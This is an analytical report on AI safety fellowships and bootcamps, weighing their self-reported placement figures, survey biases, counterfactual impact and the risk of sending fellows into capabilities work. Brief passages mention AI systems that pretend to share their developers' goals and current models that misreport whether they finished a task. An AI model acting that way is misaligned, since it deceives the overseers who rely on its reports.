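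In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7 percent when it published 100,000. The share going to the less-cited half of papers fell from 43.7 percent to just over 20 percent. In large fields, the list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year, and new papers were less likely to ever join it. Chu and Evans argue that overwhelmed readers rely on work they already know, and that so many new ideas compete for attention that none gets it for long.

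AI safety is probably still too small for this to happen within the field. If each of its 2,000 to 4,000 workers wrote two papers a year, the field would produce 4,000 to 8,000 papers annually. That rate is generous, since many of them do no research. The 631 fellows MATS had counted by its call for winter 2027 had coauthored a little over 215 papers in about five years. At the same generous rate, a field ten times larger, which is Kidd's lower target, could produce 40,000 to 80,000 papers a year, well into the range where Chu and Evans found citations becoming more concentrated.

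However, many safety researchers publish at general machine-learning conferences, where their papers already compete with tens of thousands of others each year. Citations also measure attention rather than the range of questions people study, so a field could keep citing the same famous papers while its research became more varied.

A small field can also become fixed on a few ideas if only a few people decide what gets money and mentors. AI safety depends heavily on one funder, and the largest fellowship chooses its mentors using one committee's ratings. Researchers with an unusual agenda might therefore fail to get a place long before their work has to compete for readers. At the field's present size, a second large funder, or a fellowship with different committee members, would protect such work more than limiting the number of fellows would.

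## Where participants go afterwards

Most programs report what share of their former participants now work in AI safety. Hiring is a useful check on mentors' opinions, because employers have to pay the fellows they hire. But nearly all of these figures come from the programs themselves, which use them to attract applicants and donors. Programs also find it easier to reach people who stayed in the field than people who left.

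### What MATS reports

MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, and 72 of them (46 percent) responded. Of those, 78 percent were working on alignment, with 49 percent in a job or internship and 29 percent doing independent research. Only one respondent worked on capabilities.

A 46 percent response rate implies that MATS contacted about 157 people, 85 of whom did not answer. About 56 of the respondents worked on alignment. The true share was therefore between 36 percent, if none of the 85 worked on alignment, and 90 percent, if all of them did. This 54-point gap equals the share of people who did not answer, so only a higher response rate would narrow it.

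Neither extreme is likely. Alumni who have left the field have less reason to answer, so the true share was probably below 78 percent. If alumni who did not answer were half as likely to work on alignment as those who did, the overall share would be 57 percent.

In its call for the winter 2026 cohort, MATS said that 80 percent of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10 percent had co-founded start-ups in the field that were still active. MATS counted 446 fellows at about that time. Subtracting the two cohorts that finished in 2025 leaves about 271, so the percentages amount to roughly 217 people working in the field and 27 founders. The first number is consistent with the call's statement that more than 200 of these alumni worked at organizations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, RAND and Redwood Research. The call gives no response rate, so readers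 cannot calculate bounds for the 80 percent as they can for the 2024 survey.

MATS has good reason to leave out recent graduates, since many are still in the extension, but it has not always mentioned the restriction. In its call for summer 2026, MATS applied both percentages to alumni in general, writing that about 80 percent "now work directly in AI safety/security." The definition of a founder also varies. In Kidd's appeal for donations, the 10 percent were people who had founded "orgs or teams," a broader category than active start-ups.

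When MATS advertised its autumn 2026 cohort, it had 527 alumni, but its best-known result, the 80 percent figure, still covered only the half or so who graduated before 2025 and left out the largest cohorts. In the same advertisement, MATS credits alumni with founding more than 30 initiatives. That is more than the roughly 27 founders implied by the 10 percent figure, so the count probably includes projects by later graduates or projects that are not active start-ups.

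### What counts as working in AI safety

The share of fellows who go on to work in AI safety depends heavily on what counts as such work. About five months after the spring 2024 extension ended, MATS reached 18 of the fellows who had taken it. Eleven (61 percent) were working on AI safety full-time, and another four (22 percent) were doing some related work, for a total of 83 percent. Only one (6 percent) worked at a technical safety organization.

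Six of the 18 were doing independent research and four were pursuing doctorates. Some people choose independent research and do their best work that way, while others do it between a fellowship and a job. Several of the people MATS contacted said they were between positions, or were continuing their own research while looking for a permanent one. In the 2024 survey, independent researchers made up more than a third of the people MATS counted as working on alignment, but the results do not show how many of them would have preferred a job.

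Half of the 36 people in the extension group did not take part in the follow-up, so the bounds are wide here as well. Between 31 and 81 percent of the whole group were working on AI safety full-time.

These results also allow a rough check on the mentors' predictions for winter 2023–24. Mentors predicted that 41 percent of the fellows they evaluated could get a job offer from an AI safety team and 16 percent could found an organization within a year. The 18 fellows from that cohort who took an extension should have been among the stronger ones. By December 2024, one of them had joined a technical safety organization and another had co-founded a new organization, Decode Research. Some of the others may have turned down offers, and 18 people is a small sample, but the results suggest that the mentors were too optimistic about the job market, their fellows or both.

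MATS blamed a gap between the number of safety positions and the number of researchers who wanted them. In a separate survey at the end of the extension, most of the 16 fellows who responded were worried about competition for jobs and requirements such as three to five years of engineering experience. The uncertainties they listed included whether rejoining MATS was their best realistic option.

### The 2025 alumni survey

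MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. It published the results in *Where do MATS alumni go?*, part of the unsigned analysis of its selection data. If MATS sent the survey to all 446 alumni, 28 percent responded. The true share of alumni for any result could then lie anywhere in a 72-point range, because the other 72 percent could have answered either way.

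Recent fellows were more likely to respond to the survey. The results by cohort include 33 of the 98 fellows from summer 2025, but only 10 of the 63 from winter 2023–24. The survey therefore has the least information about people who left long enough ago to have settled into a career.

The employment figures are unusable. Across all cohorts, the table lists 101 of 106 respondents at an AI safety organization and 86 at a frontier lab, a company that builds the most advanced AI models. At least 81 people would have to be in both groups, as someone on a safety team at Anthropic might reasonably be. But the table also puts all 18 respondents from the summer 2025 extension at frontier labs, even though that cohort's main program had only ended in August. The accompanying text gives a much lower figure, with 50 to 80 percent or more of respondents in each cohort working at AI safety nonprofits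 or companies. MATS would have to check the original answers to find out which is right.

The survey also asked alumni what they thought they had gained from MATS, and again the text does not match the table. According to the text, the main answers were professional connections and a stronger résumé.

| What alumni said they gained | Respondents |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
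| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skill was the most common single answer, and connections came third. The text is right only if résumés, connections and references are counted together, which gives 75 mentions. Alumni seem to value MATS both for what they learned and for the evidence it gave employers. The 21 mentions of a mentor's reference fit what employers told MATS Research about how they hire.

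Among respondents from the summer 2023 to summer 2024 cohorts, 33 of 43 had received funding after MATS, compared with 16 of 63 from the next two cohorts. This drop does not necessarily mean that quality declined. The later fellows had had less time to apply, and fewer of them need a grant from somebody else because MATS now pays for the extension. MATS also counted missing answers as "no," and given the errors in the employment columns, the funding column may also contain errors.

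### Fellows who take another fellowship

The broadest dataset comes from outside the programs. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programs he thought could lead directly to a job: MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, Talos, Tarbell, Apart, IAPS and PIBBSS. He manually recorded which other AI safety fellowships each person had done.

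Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5 percent) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before the program that put them in the dataset and 72 (11.1 percent) had done one afterwards, so at least 13 people had done three or more. Clay was surprised that so many took another fellowship after one that should have prepared them for a job, and thought it did not seem very efficient. A commenter was less troubled, arguing that if a fellowship is a way of paying for a career change, some people will need three months and others six.

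The programs differ a good deal:

| Program | People in the dataset | Did a fellowship before | Did a fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

ERA participants go on to another fellowship more often than MATS participants do, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. MATS may prepare people better for jobs, but it also admits people who are closer to being employable, and its extension lets them do up to a year of further research without entering another program.

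By Clay's figures, there are 700 to 1,400 jobs to fill each year and 2,000 to 2,500 people completing research fellowships, so between 30 and 72 percent of completions cannot lead straight to a job in the field. If about 11 percent of participants take another fellowship, that accounts for only a small part of the gap. The rest would have to be students returning to their degrees, people who kept their old jobs, or people without work in the field.

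The real share of repeat fellows is probably higher than 11 percent. Clay's dataset includes people who were still in a fellowship and had not had the chance to start another. He also relied on LinkedIn, and he notes that people are less likely to list less competitive programs there. His nine programs did not include SPAR, and many SPAR participants hope to move on to a full-time fellowship. He found 13 people who had gone directly between SPAR and MATS, which tied with GovAI and ERA for the strongest link in the dataset.

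Clay also estimated that around 80 percent of the fellows were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. He called this a preliminary result, produced quickly using AI tools and his own judgment without a formal definition. Several commenters were surprised that it was so high. The estimate closely matches MATS's own figure but, unlike that figure, doesn't depend on fellows answering a survey, which makes the lowest bound from the 2024 survey look unlikely. But Clay's method may have a similar bias, because people who list a safety fellowship on LinkedIn may be more attached to the field than those who leave it off.

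When a commenter asked how many fellows had gone to frontier AI companies, Clay informally estimated 4.5 percent, or around 30 people, excluding anyone explicitly on a safety team. Some of them may not do capabilities work, since these companies also employ people in areas such as policy and security. The estimate is about three times the 1.4 percent who told MATS in 2024 that they worked on capabilities, but that 1.4 percent was one person, and the two figures measure different things. People also disagree about whether a job at one of these companies is a good outcome.

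### Other fellowships

Anthropic, unusually, has published comparable results for a small early cohort and a much larger program. According to Anthropic, over 80 percent of fellows in the first cohort produced papers, and more than 40 percent later joined the company full-time. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that the company planned that cohort for only 10 to 15 people. If it kept to that plan, as few as five fellows could have joined.

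The program has grown rapidly since then. When it invited applications for January 2027, Anthropic said more than 200 fellows had taken part since early 2025. Over 65 percent had published work from the fellowship, and over 35 percent of those in past cohorts had joined Anthropic to work on safety.

Both percentages are lower than the first cohort's, but this is weak evidence of a decline. In a cohort of 12, one extra hire changes the hiring rate by 8 points, more than the difference between 40 and 35 percent. The drop in publications is larger, but the fellowship has shrunk from six months to four, and the most recent fellows may still be writing up their results. Anthropic has hired 35 percent of 200 fellows, or 70 people. The program seems to have expanded more than tenfold with little change in the share of fellows the company wanted to keep.

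Anthropic could also have lowered its hiring standard as it grew. But it pays these people's salaries and has watched them work for four months, so its hiring decisions are better evidence of their ability than a survey answer. Those decisions also depend on what Anthropic needs, and other safety organizations may need different people. Anthropic says it has supported many more fellows in working on safety elsewhere, but it doesn't give a number.

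Astra has a similar connection to employers. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* states that over 80 percent of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, at organizations including Redwood Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute. Constellation expects many fellows to join their mentors' organizations. This should produce a high placement rate, because employers help choose the fellows and can treat the program as a long work trial.

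Some of Astra's first fellows now supervise others. Aryan Bhatt worked with Buck Shlegeris during the program, went on to run a team at Redwood Research and became an Astra mentor. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean first worked with Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra, later co-founded the AI Futures Project and are now mentors too. Constellation chose these people for its testimonials, so they are not typical, but they show that a fellowship can produce supervisors within a few years. Constellation gives no employment figure for any later cohort.

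LASR Labs, a London program in which teams of three or four people write a paper together, reports the highest share of alumni going on to work in AI safety or security, at 90 percent. It gave this figure in an early call for applications and again in its calls for summer 2026 and winter 2027. The share may have stayed the same as new cohorts graduated, or LASR may have stopped updating the figure.

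LASR's wording also makes its figure hard to compare with MATS's. MATS counts people who work in the field now, while LASR counts people who "have gone on to work" in it, which could include some who have since left. If 90 percent of a cohort entered the field and a tenth of those remaining left each year, about 66 percent of the cohort would still be there after three years, but the program could still report that 90 percent had gone on to work in AI safety.

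LASR's papers seem to have reached more selective venues. All five of its 2024 papers got into workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops are usually easier to get into than the main conference. In 2025, LASR had three papers in the main conference, and half of the papers from its spring cohort were accepted at NeurIPS. A supervisor and several fellows share each paper, so these results are better evidence about the teams than about any one fellow.

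Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, had 129 alumni from seven cohorts by spring 2026. It lists the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind among their employers and names three organizations they founded: PRISM Evals, Catalyze Impact and Moirai. It does not say what share of alumni work in AI safety. It also lists Anthropic's fellowship as a destination, which fits Clay's finding that about 15 percent of Pivotal's alumni went on to another program. Pivotal reports that fellows rated its quality 8.8 out of 10, but cautions that satisfaction scores are easy to game and are not the same as research impact.

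SPAR has the most participants but is among the programs with the least information about them. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* says that most projects lead to published papers or preprints. This is a lower standard than acceptance at a conference, because a preprint doesn't need a reviewer's approval. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, about 50 percent more than in the previous round. It has apparently not published how many participants found jobs. Many of them are students or already have jobs, so an employment rate would mean less than it does for MATS. SPAR could still report what share of participants entered a full-time fellowship or a safety job within a year, and whether that share changed as it added projects.

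### Bootcamps

Employment is a less suitable test for bootcamps, which last a few weeks and mainly prepare people for the next step. Redwood Research ran an early one in 2022, a machine-learning course called MLAB, and followed it with an interpretability program called REMIX. ARENA now publishes the most detailed results of any bootcamp. It surveys participants before the course and on the last day.

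ARENA has kept its in-person course at about the same size while applications have risen:

| Course | Applications | Participants | Average enjoyment out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | about 330 | 28 | 9.3 |
| 6.0 (September–October 2025) | about 280 | 27 | 8.9 |
| 7.0 (January–February 2026) | about 370 | 29 | 9.7 |
| 8.0 (May–June 2026) | 571 | 26 | 8.8 |

The ratings come from the reports on each course. ARENA called the 5.0 score its highest up to then and considered the slightly lower 6.0 score comparable. In its report on 7.0, however, ARENA gives the 6.0 score as 8.7. With either figure for 6.0, the ratings rise and fall without a clear trend, and the most competitive course scored about a point lower than the one before it.

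The participants in ARENA 8.0 had stronger academic records than those in 7.0. Twelve of the 26 had or were working toward a doctorate, compared with seven of 29 in 7.0. But the 8.0 participants rated their own skills lower at the start in two of the three main subjects. ARENA suggests this was because researchers from other sciences were more aware of how much they had to learn.

| Subject | 7.0: before and after | 8.0: before and after |
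|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 to 6.0 |
| Evaluations of language models | 4.5 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 7.3 |

The average self-rated gain across the three subjects was 3.2 points in ARENA 7.0 and 3.1 in ARENA 8.0, so the two groups thought they had learned about the same amount. ARENA already gives applicants a coding test, and a similar test on the last day would show more reliably than self-ratings whether participants in one course had learned more than those in another.

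ARENA described the career results of ARENA 8.0 as "an exceptional return into the AI safety talent pool." On the last day, six participants had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up. All six had confirmed their jobs before the course began, so ARENA did not place them, though it may help them do those jobs better. Another six participants were in at least one hiring process, eight were applying, five planned to apply and one wanted to work in a neighboring field.

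Two of the six people in hiring processes got there directly through being at ARENA, which is the stronger evidence that the course had an effect. After 7.0, four of the 29 participants were in hiring processes, one of them as a direct result of the course, and another 24 were applying or planning to apply. The apparent improvement from no confirmed jobs in 7.0 to six in 8.0 reflects admissions more than the course's effect. Eight participants in 8.0 came from AI safety work or fellowships, while ARENA listed only three AI safety researchers in 7.0.

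A survey on the last day cannot show how many of the people who planned to apply eventually found work. Some alumni have done well, such as Liza Tennant, who took ARENA 5.0, became a researcher at Google DeepMind and returned as a guest speaker. ARENA could find out how typical that is by contacting everyone from 5.0 and 6.0 now. It already introduces current participants to alumni who work in AI safety, but those alumni would be the easiest to find.

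ARENA's reports also show a small sign of strain from growth. The course takes place at LISA, the London office that also hosts Pivotal and LASR. Participants in ARENA 8.0 found the office lively and useful, but four said it had become crowded enough to affect their concentration. The average rating for being based there fell from 9.9 out of 10 in ARENA 7.0 to 9.4 in 8.0. ARENA wants to expand soon, so it may need more space as well as more teachers.

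ML4Good has expanded by running its course in more places, and has announced four more eight-day bootcamps in Europe for summer 2026, with one track for technical work and another for governance and strategy. It keeps in touch with its alumni and has held a meetup in London, but it does not appear to publish how many found jobs or entered a fellowship. Because its courses are short and aimed at people from varied backgrounds, the share who take a further step within a year would be a fairer measure than the share who get a job.

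### Whether results have changed with growth

No program has published a proper comparison of its employment results as it grew. Most give one percentage for all past cohorts combined, which can hide a decline. If 90 percent of a program's first 100 graduates found work in the field but only 70 percent of the next 50 did, the combined figure would still be 83 percent.

As with publications, a fair comparison would check each cohort at the same point after its program and use the same definition of a safety job. It would also count independent research, doctorates and further fellowships separately. Programs could look up people who do not answer a survey, as Clay did with LinkedIn. He says his dataset could be used to measure retention after one, two and three years, and offers the data to researchers who request it.

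Ideally, someone outside the program would count where participants go. AI Safety Camp paid the consultancy Arb Research for an assessment. The resulting report, Holton and Yagudin's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, includes a note on conflicts of interest. Both of Arb's directors had attended the camp, and the camp's organizers were invited to comment before publication. In a field this small, a program may struggle to find a knowledgeable evaluator with no connection to it, but disclosing the connections at least lets readers take them into account.

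| Program | People counted | Main result | Comparison as it grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 survey | 72 of about 157 alumni | 78% working on alignment | None |
| MATS, extension follow-up | 18 of 36 fellows, December 2024 | 61% full-time on AI safety | None |
| MATS, 2025 survey | 123 alumni | Reasons for MATS's impact; employment data unusable | By cohort, with 4 to 20 people in each group |
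| MATS, advertised since 2025 | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | 80% in AI safety or security; 10% founders | None; omits later cohorts |
| Nine fellowships, Clay's dataset | 647 people with LinkedIn profiles | 11.1% took another fellowship; about 80% in AI safety | None yet |
| Anthropic Fellows | First cohort, then more than 200 fellows | Over 40%, then over 35%, joined Anthropic | Possible from two announcements, but the first cohort was tiny |
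| Astra | First cohort | Over 80% full-time in AI safety | None |
| LASR Labs | Alumni of previous cohorts | 90% went on to AI safety or security | Same figure in three calls |
| Pivotal | 129 alumni | Names of employers and three new organizations | None |
| SPAR | Projects | Most lead to papers or preprints | None |
| ARENA | All participants, on the last day | Self-rated skills and career plans | Yes for skills and satisfaction, but the course did not grow |
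| ML4Good | No published count found | No employment figure found | None |

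## How much difference the programs made, and in which direction

MATS can count how many of its former fellows work in AI safety, but not how many of them would be doing so without the program. The difference between the two numbers is the program's counterfactual impact. The 80 percent placement rate that MATS advertises is weak evidence of this impact, because a program that admits one applicant in twenty picks people who were likely to succeed anyway.

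Better selection can raise a program's placement rate while reducing the difference it makes. Suppose 2,000 people apply for 100 places, and 400 of them would find safety jobs within two years without the program. If the program fills 70 places from those 400, it can report a 70 percent placement rate without having helped anyone get a safety job. A less selective program might place only 40 percent of its fellows, but if just 10 percent would have found jobs anyway, it has changed the careers of 30 in every 100.

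The field's gain from a placement also depends on who would have had the job otherwise. If the employer would have hired someone nearly as good, the field gains only the difference between the two people, whereas it gains a whole researcher if the post would have stayed empty. Employers leave posts empty when nobody meets their standard, so some placements are probably pure gains, but there are also more graduates than openings. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* pointed out that founders are different, because without them the organization and its jobs might not exist.

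Kidd has said that MATS aims more to speed up people already heading into AI safety than to convert others. He thinks the right comparison is with a junior researcher who applies for a grant, moves to a research hub and hopes a mentor answers their emails. Saving a year on that route adds about 3 percent to a 30-year career. But if AI will take over most research in three years, someone who starts now rather than next year gets three useful years instead of two, or 50 percent more.

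The programs' net benefit also depends on the value of the work people leave behind. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* asked whether Bergal had allowed for this, and doubted that someone with ten years' experience feeding the homeless should switch to AI safety. Another commenter said they knew two public health doctors who now do exceptional work on AI risk. Most MATS fellows come from technical fields, so the work they give up is usually less socially valuable than public health or feeding the homeless.

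### What former fellows say

In its 2024 alumni survey, MATS asked 72 people from its first four cohorts how the program had affected their careers. Just over half had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. When MATS asked how it had helped with those applications, 49 percent mentioned better research or technical skills, 38 percent mentioned a record they could show employers, and 8 percent said it had not contributed.

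Better skills benefit the field wherever a fellow ends up working, but a well-known program on a résumé may only put the fellow ahead of an equally capable candidate. The credential does benefit the field if it helps employers avoid bad hires, which matters a good deal to organizations short of supervisors.

About two thirds of respondents had published alignment research during or since MATS, most often as a post on LessWrong. Asked about these publications, 78 percent said they "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. MATS reports the two answers together, which leaves the size of the effect unclear. If "possibly" means a 30 percent chance and "probably" means 70 percent, MATS was responsible for between 23 and 55 percent of the publications. Ten percent of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 8 percent said it had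 made one much better.

A few alumni described downsides. One thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job. Another left feeling that they had no place in the AI safety community, and became less involved. A third, who would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, was less than 70 percent confident that the change was for the better.

None of these people could know what career they would have had without MATS, and people who valued the program were probably more likely to answer. In its analysis of the 2025 survey, MATS cautions that the credit alumni give it reflects their subjective view, not a controlled estimate.

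Founders give the strongest testimony. Marius Hobbhahn told Bergal that Apollo Research "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS," where he had time to develop an agenda, run experiments and find his first colleagues. In the 2024 survey, the founder of Cadenza Labs thought the organization probably would not have existed in any form otherwise, while the founder of PRISM Eval chose "possibly." The respondent from Timaeus thought something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later.

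Hobbhahn also credits personal grants, his MATS mentor Evan Hubinger, people in the Bay Area who urged him to try, and Apollo's first donors. Apollo might not have started if any one of them had been missing, so the mentor, the donors and MATS could each truthfully claim to have been necessary. A funder who added up those claims would count Apollo several times. Similarly, Adam Kaufman needed an internship at Redwood Research to get his job there, and MATS provided it, but he also credits a Harvard student group and a conversation with Buck Shlegeris.

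Kidd expects that most of the alumni who founded something were already interested in doing so. He did little to encourage them beyond giving a short talk in each program and inviting potential founders to speak to him.

Hobbhahn started Apollo after concluding that the biggest danger was an AI system that only pretends to share its developers' goals, and that nobody was building tests for this. Without Apollo, the field would probably still have had such tests eventually, but the delay would have mattered.

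### The 2023 career survey

Coefficient Giving ran a broader survey in 2020 and again in 2023, asking people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had shaped their careers. They included staff at AI companies and at technical and policy organizations, as well as promising people early in their careers. In one part of the survey, they listed their four most important influences without suggestions to choose from. The 60 percent that Bergal cites is the share of 2023 respondents who listed at least one program or organization her team was funding. The table shows some of the answers from the 329 people who took part that year.

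| Influence | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective Altruism Global conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Redwood Research's bootcamps, MLAB and REMIX | 7 | 2% |
| SERI MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course | 5 | 2% |

The survey answers mainly support university groups, career advice and conferences, which bring people into the field. They are much weaker evidence for fellowships and bootcamps, which few respondents listed. The 60 percent figure is therefore of little use in deciding whether to enlarge MATS.

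The 2 percent for MATS doesn't show that it had little effect, either. Bergal says the survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, and MATS began only in late 2021. It had only about 160 alumni by the end of summer 2023. People also tend to discover a university group before they choose a career and a fellowship afterwards, so they may give the group more credit even if the fellowship got them the job.

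Bergal lists several biases in the survey. Her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organizations that do capacity-building themselves. Because Coefficient Giving ran the survey, respondents may have been more likely to think of the programs it funds. She says her team tries to correct for some of these biases when using the results.

The survey also has a bias that is harder to correct, because it misses most people who don't enter the field. If 100 students join a university group and five go into AI safety, all five may name the group as a major influence, but the survey would miss most of the other 95, including any the group put off. It can therefore show which experiences are common among people who entered the field, but not how much each experience raises the chance of entering it.

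Kidd's list, which he gave Bergal separately, shows how hard it is to rank influences. He put his university's effective altruism group first, the online reading group at SERI MATS fifth, and its research phase seventh and last. Yet during the research phase, he sent an organizer a document on how to improve SERI MATS, which led to his job running it.

### Comparing fellows with the waitlist

MATS could get a much better estimate by following people it nearly admitted. In summer 2026, it made about 120 offers and waitlisted about 63 more applicants. Selection is noisy enough that the last people to get an offer and the first to miss one should be similar. If the fellows do much better two years later, the program probably caused most of the difference.

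The comparison has to be made within each stream, because each stream ranks its own applicants. MATS would also need to collect results for both groups in the same way, for example from public profiles, because people who were not accepted have less reason to answer a survey.

The groups would have to be fairly large. If half of the waitlisted people were working in AI safety after two years and the program raised this to 70 percent, MATS would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise at the usual standard of statistical significance. With the 63 per group from summer 2026, the chance would be about 63 percent, so MATS would have to add at least one other cohort. If the program raised employment only from 50 to 60 percent, MATS would need about 390 people in each group, or the waitlists of more than six cohorts. At three cohorts a year, that would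 take about two years.

Some people on the waitlist will get in later because someone declines an offer or because they reapply. MATS should still count them in the waitlisted group, since dropping them would remove some of its strongest members. But counting them there makes the program's effect look smaller. If one in five waitlisted people joins a later cohort and benefits as much as anyone else, a true effect of 20 points will appear as 16, and the comparison will need about 145 people per group. The analysis of MATS's selection data already recommends recording what happened to returning applicants the first time they applied, which would make them easier to trace.

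MATS could get a cleaner comparison with a lottery, admitting the 60 strongest applicants outright and drawing lots among the next 120 for the other 60 places. After two cohorts, each group would have 120 people, more than enough to detect a rise from 50 to 70 percent. If MATS can barely distinguish between applicants near the cutoff, it would lose little by choosing among them at random.

Kidd has set out the strongest case he can for a randomized trial at MATS. He assumed that 6 to 18 months would be enough to learn how much impact the program has, and noted that the risk falls on "broader civilization," not on the participants. A lottery limited to applicants near the cutoff would keep that risk small, because MATS would still admit everyone it was confident about.

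Either test would measure the effect on people near the cutoff, who may benefit more or less than the strongest fellows. This is useful for deciding whether to grow a program, because a larger one would mostly add people near the cutoff. But neither test would account for displacement. If a fellow gets a job that a waitlisted applicant would otherwise have had, the fellow counts as a success and the applicant as a failure, even though the number of people in the field has not changed.

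Employment is also only a rough measure of how well the programs achieve their purpose. Kidd wants an independent evaluator for AI safety, like the charity evaluator GiveWell, and said he would fund one if he didn't have a conflict of interest. He warned that nobody can directly observe a reduction in existential risk in the near term, and that the available substitute measures could be highly misleading. An evaluator could at least have experts judge the work of fellows and waitlisted applicants without knowing who had attended, though the experts would still have to agree on which work makes AI safer.

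### Fellows who join AI companies

A program that changes many careers can still do harm if it sends people into work that brings dangerous AI systems closer. Adam Scholl, who helped with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's AIRCS workshops, did recruiting that led someone to do capabilities work at OpenAI. Scholl calls such outcomes "paradoxical impact," because the recruiter changes the person's career roughly as planned, but the effect on the world is the opposite of what the recruiter intended. His favorite example is the chemist Fritz Haber, whose discoveries led to cheap fertilizer, explosives and chemical weapons, and may have both saved and killed millions of people.

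Scholl also asked whether there might currently be more easy ways to increase the danger from AI than to reduce it. If so, a program that gives capable people a general interest in AI could do harm on average, even if most of them mean well.

Kidd answered that only about 2 percent of MATS alumni do capabilities work at the leading AI companies, and that very few work at OpenAI at all. He first wrote that 27 percent worked on safety at those companies, and Scholl said he would be very alarmed by that in Kidd's position. But Kidd had misdescribed the figure, which was the share of alumni in AI safety who worked at any for-profit company, including small safety startups. That group makes up 22 percent of all alumni.

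When the institute was running its workshops, people in AI safety did not yet shun OpenAI. Kidd concluded from Scholl's story that some of the companies MATS alumni join today could lose the field's trust in the same way. He said he did not know what to do about this beyond encouraging alumni to think carefully about their careers and question their assumptions. He accepts that some people will end up doing counterproductive work as the field grows.

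Oliver Habryka objects even to many of the safety jobs. He thinks safety researchers can claim, at most, to have produced evidence of how difficult alignment is. He also thinks those who work at the leading AI companies have set that effort back enormously, because these jobs pressure huge numbers of people to understate the difficulty and the risks.

His rough test is that a program is probably harmful if it mainly moves people into places that reward building more powerful AI or becoming more powerful themselves, and probably helpful if it puts them in positions where their main incentive is to give others an accurate understanding of what is going on. He called this his best short version of a judgment he could not reduce to a sentence.

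The Anthropic Fellows Program would do badly on this test, since more than a third of its past fellows have joined the company. Tarbell, a fellowship for journalists, would probably do well. MATS falls in between, with many alumni at nonprofits and in government and about a fifth at for-profit companies. The test is valid only if Habryka is right about how company jobs affect people. Someone could check his claim by comparing what alumni wrote about AI risk before and after joining a company, and doing the same for alumni who went to nonprofits.

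Another commenter on Kidd's post defended the routine safety work that companies need. Today's models often write insecure code or misreport whether they finished a task, so a person who catches one doing this can't tell whether it was deliberate. If companies trained models to make fewer such errors, the deliberate cases would be easier to spot. The commenter believed there was a better than even chance that doing this kind of work well would be enough to produce trustworthy AI systems that could then help align more powerful ones. The main drawback, in the commenter's view, is that the work makes companies look more careful than they are and prevents some incidents that would have served as warnings.

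Habryka replied that some of this work could be good, but that most of it would just make models more useful. He imagined a startup that sells a task for training models to navigate Wikipedia and calls it safety work because it reduces false statements. So whether a fellow's job counts as safety work may depend on who classifies it.

MATS's own survey has this problem. Three alumni described their work as capabilities. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and one of those two also worked on alignment. The third was supporting startups meant to improve AI safety. MATS published a figure of 1.4 percent for alumni working on capabilities, but two of the three answered too late to be counted. Including them would raise the figure to about 4 percent.

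### How much harm one capabilities hire does

Many replies to this worry compare the number of people who go into safety with the number who go into capabilities. A commenter speaking for MATS wrote under Bergal's post that its alumni hold eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. That ratio is far worse than the earlier ones. In the 2024 survey, 56 people worked in safety and one in capabilities, and Kidd's estimate of 2 percent implies about 40 to one. The commenter did not explain the gap. The newer ratio may include capabilities jobs outside the leading companies, or more alumni may have moved into capabilities work.

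Another reply is that an extra person matters more in a small field. A different commenter on Bergal's post supposed, for illustration, that there were 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers. If MATS sent 500 people into each field, safety would grow by 50 percent and capabilities by 5 percent, and capabilities researchers would outnumber safety researchers by 7 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. The commenter thought an even split was very pessimistic.

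The argument works if safety mainly has to keep pace with capabilities. It is less convincing if the main need is time, because the 500 extra capabilities researchers would still bring dangerous systems closer. The next commenter added that safety methods that work on current models can speed up capabilities by making those models more useful, yet fail on systems much smarter than people. On that view, some of the 500 people counted as safety researchers should be counted as capabilities researchers.

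In 2023, MATS estimated that one more fellow working on safety was worth 5 to 10 more typical capabilities researchers. It reasoned that most capabilities researchers do unimportant work, such as image generation, and that safety has more easy problems left to solve. The MATS commenter under Bergal's post now puts the figure closer to 100, without giving a reason for the change, though they said 10 "isn't crazy."

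MATS's 2023 estimate implies that if a safety researcher does one unit of good, a capabilities hire does 0.1 to 0.2 units of harm. The newer estimate implies 0.01 units. The table applies a range of harm values to 100 hypothetical fellows.

| Harm done by one capabilities hire | Program gets credit for all 80 safety and 10 capabilities jobs | Program adds 20 to safety and 5 to capabilities | Program adds 20 to safety and keeps 5 out of capabilities |
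|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 79.9 | 19.95 | 20.05 |
| 0.2 | 78 | 19 | 21 |
| 1 | 70 | 15 | 25 |
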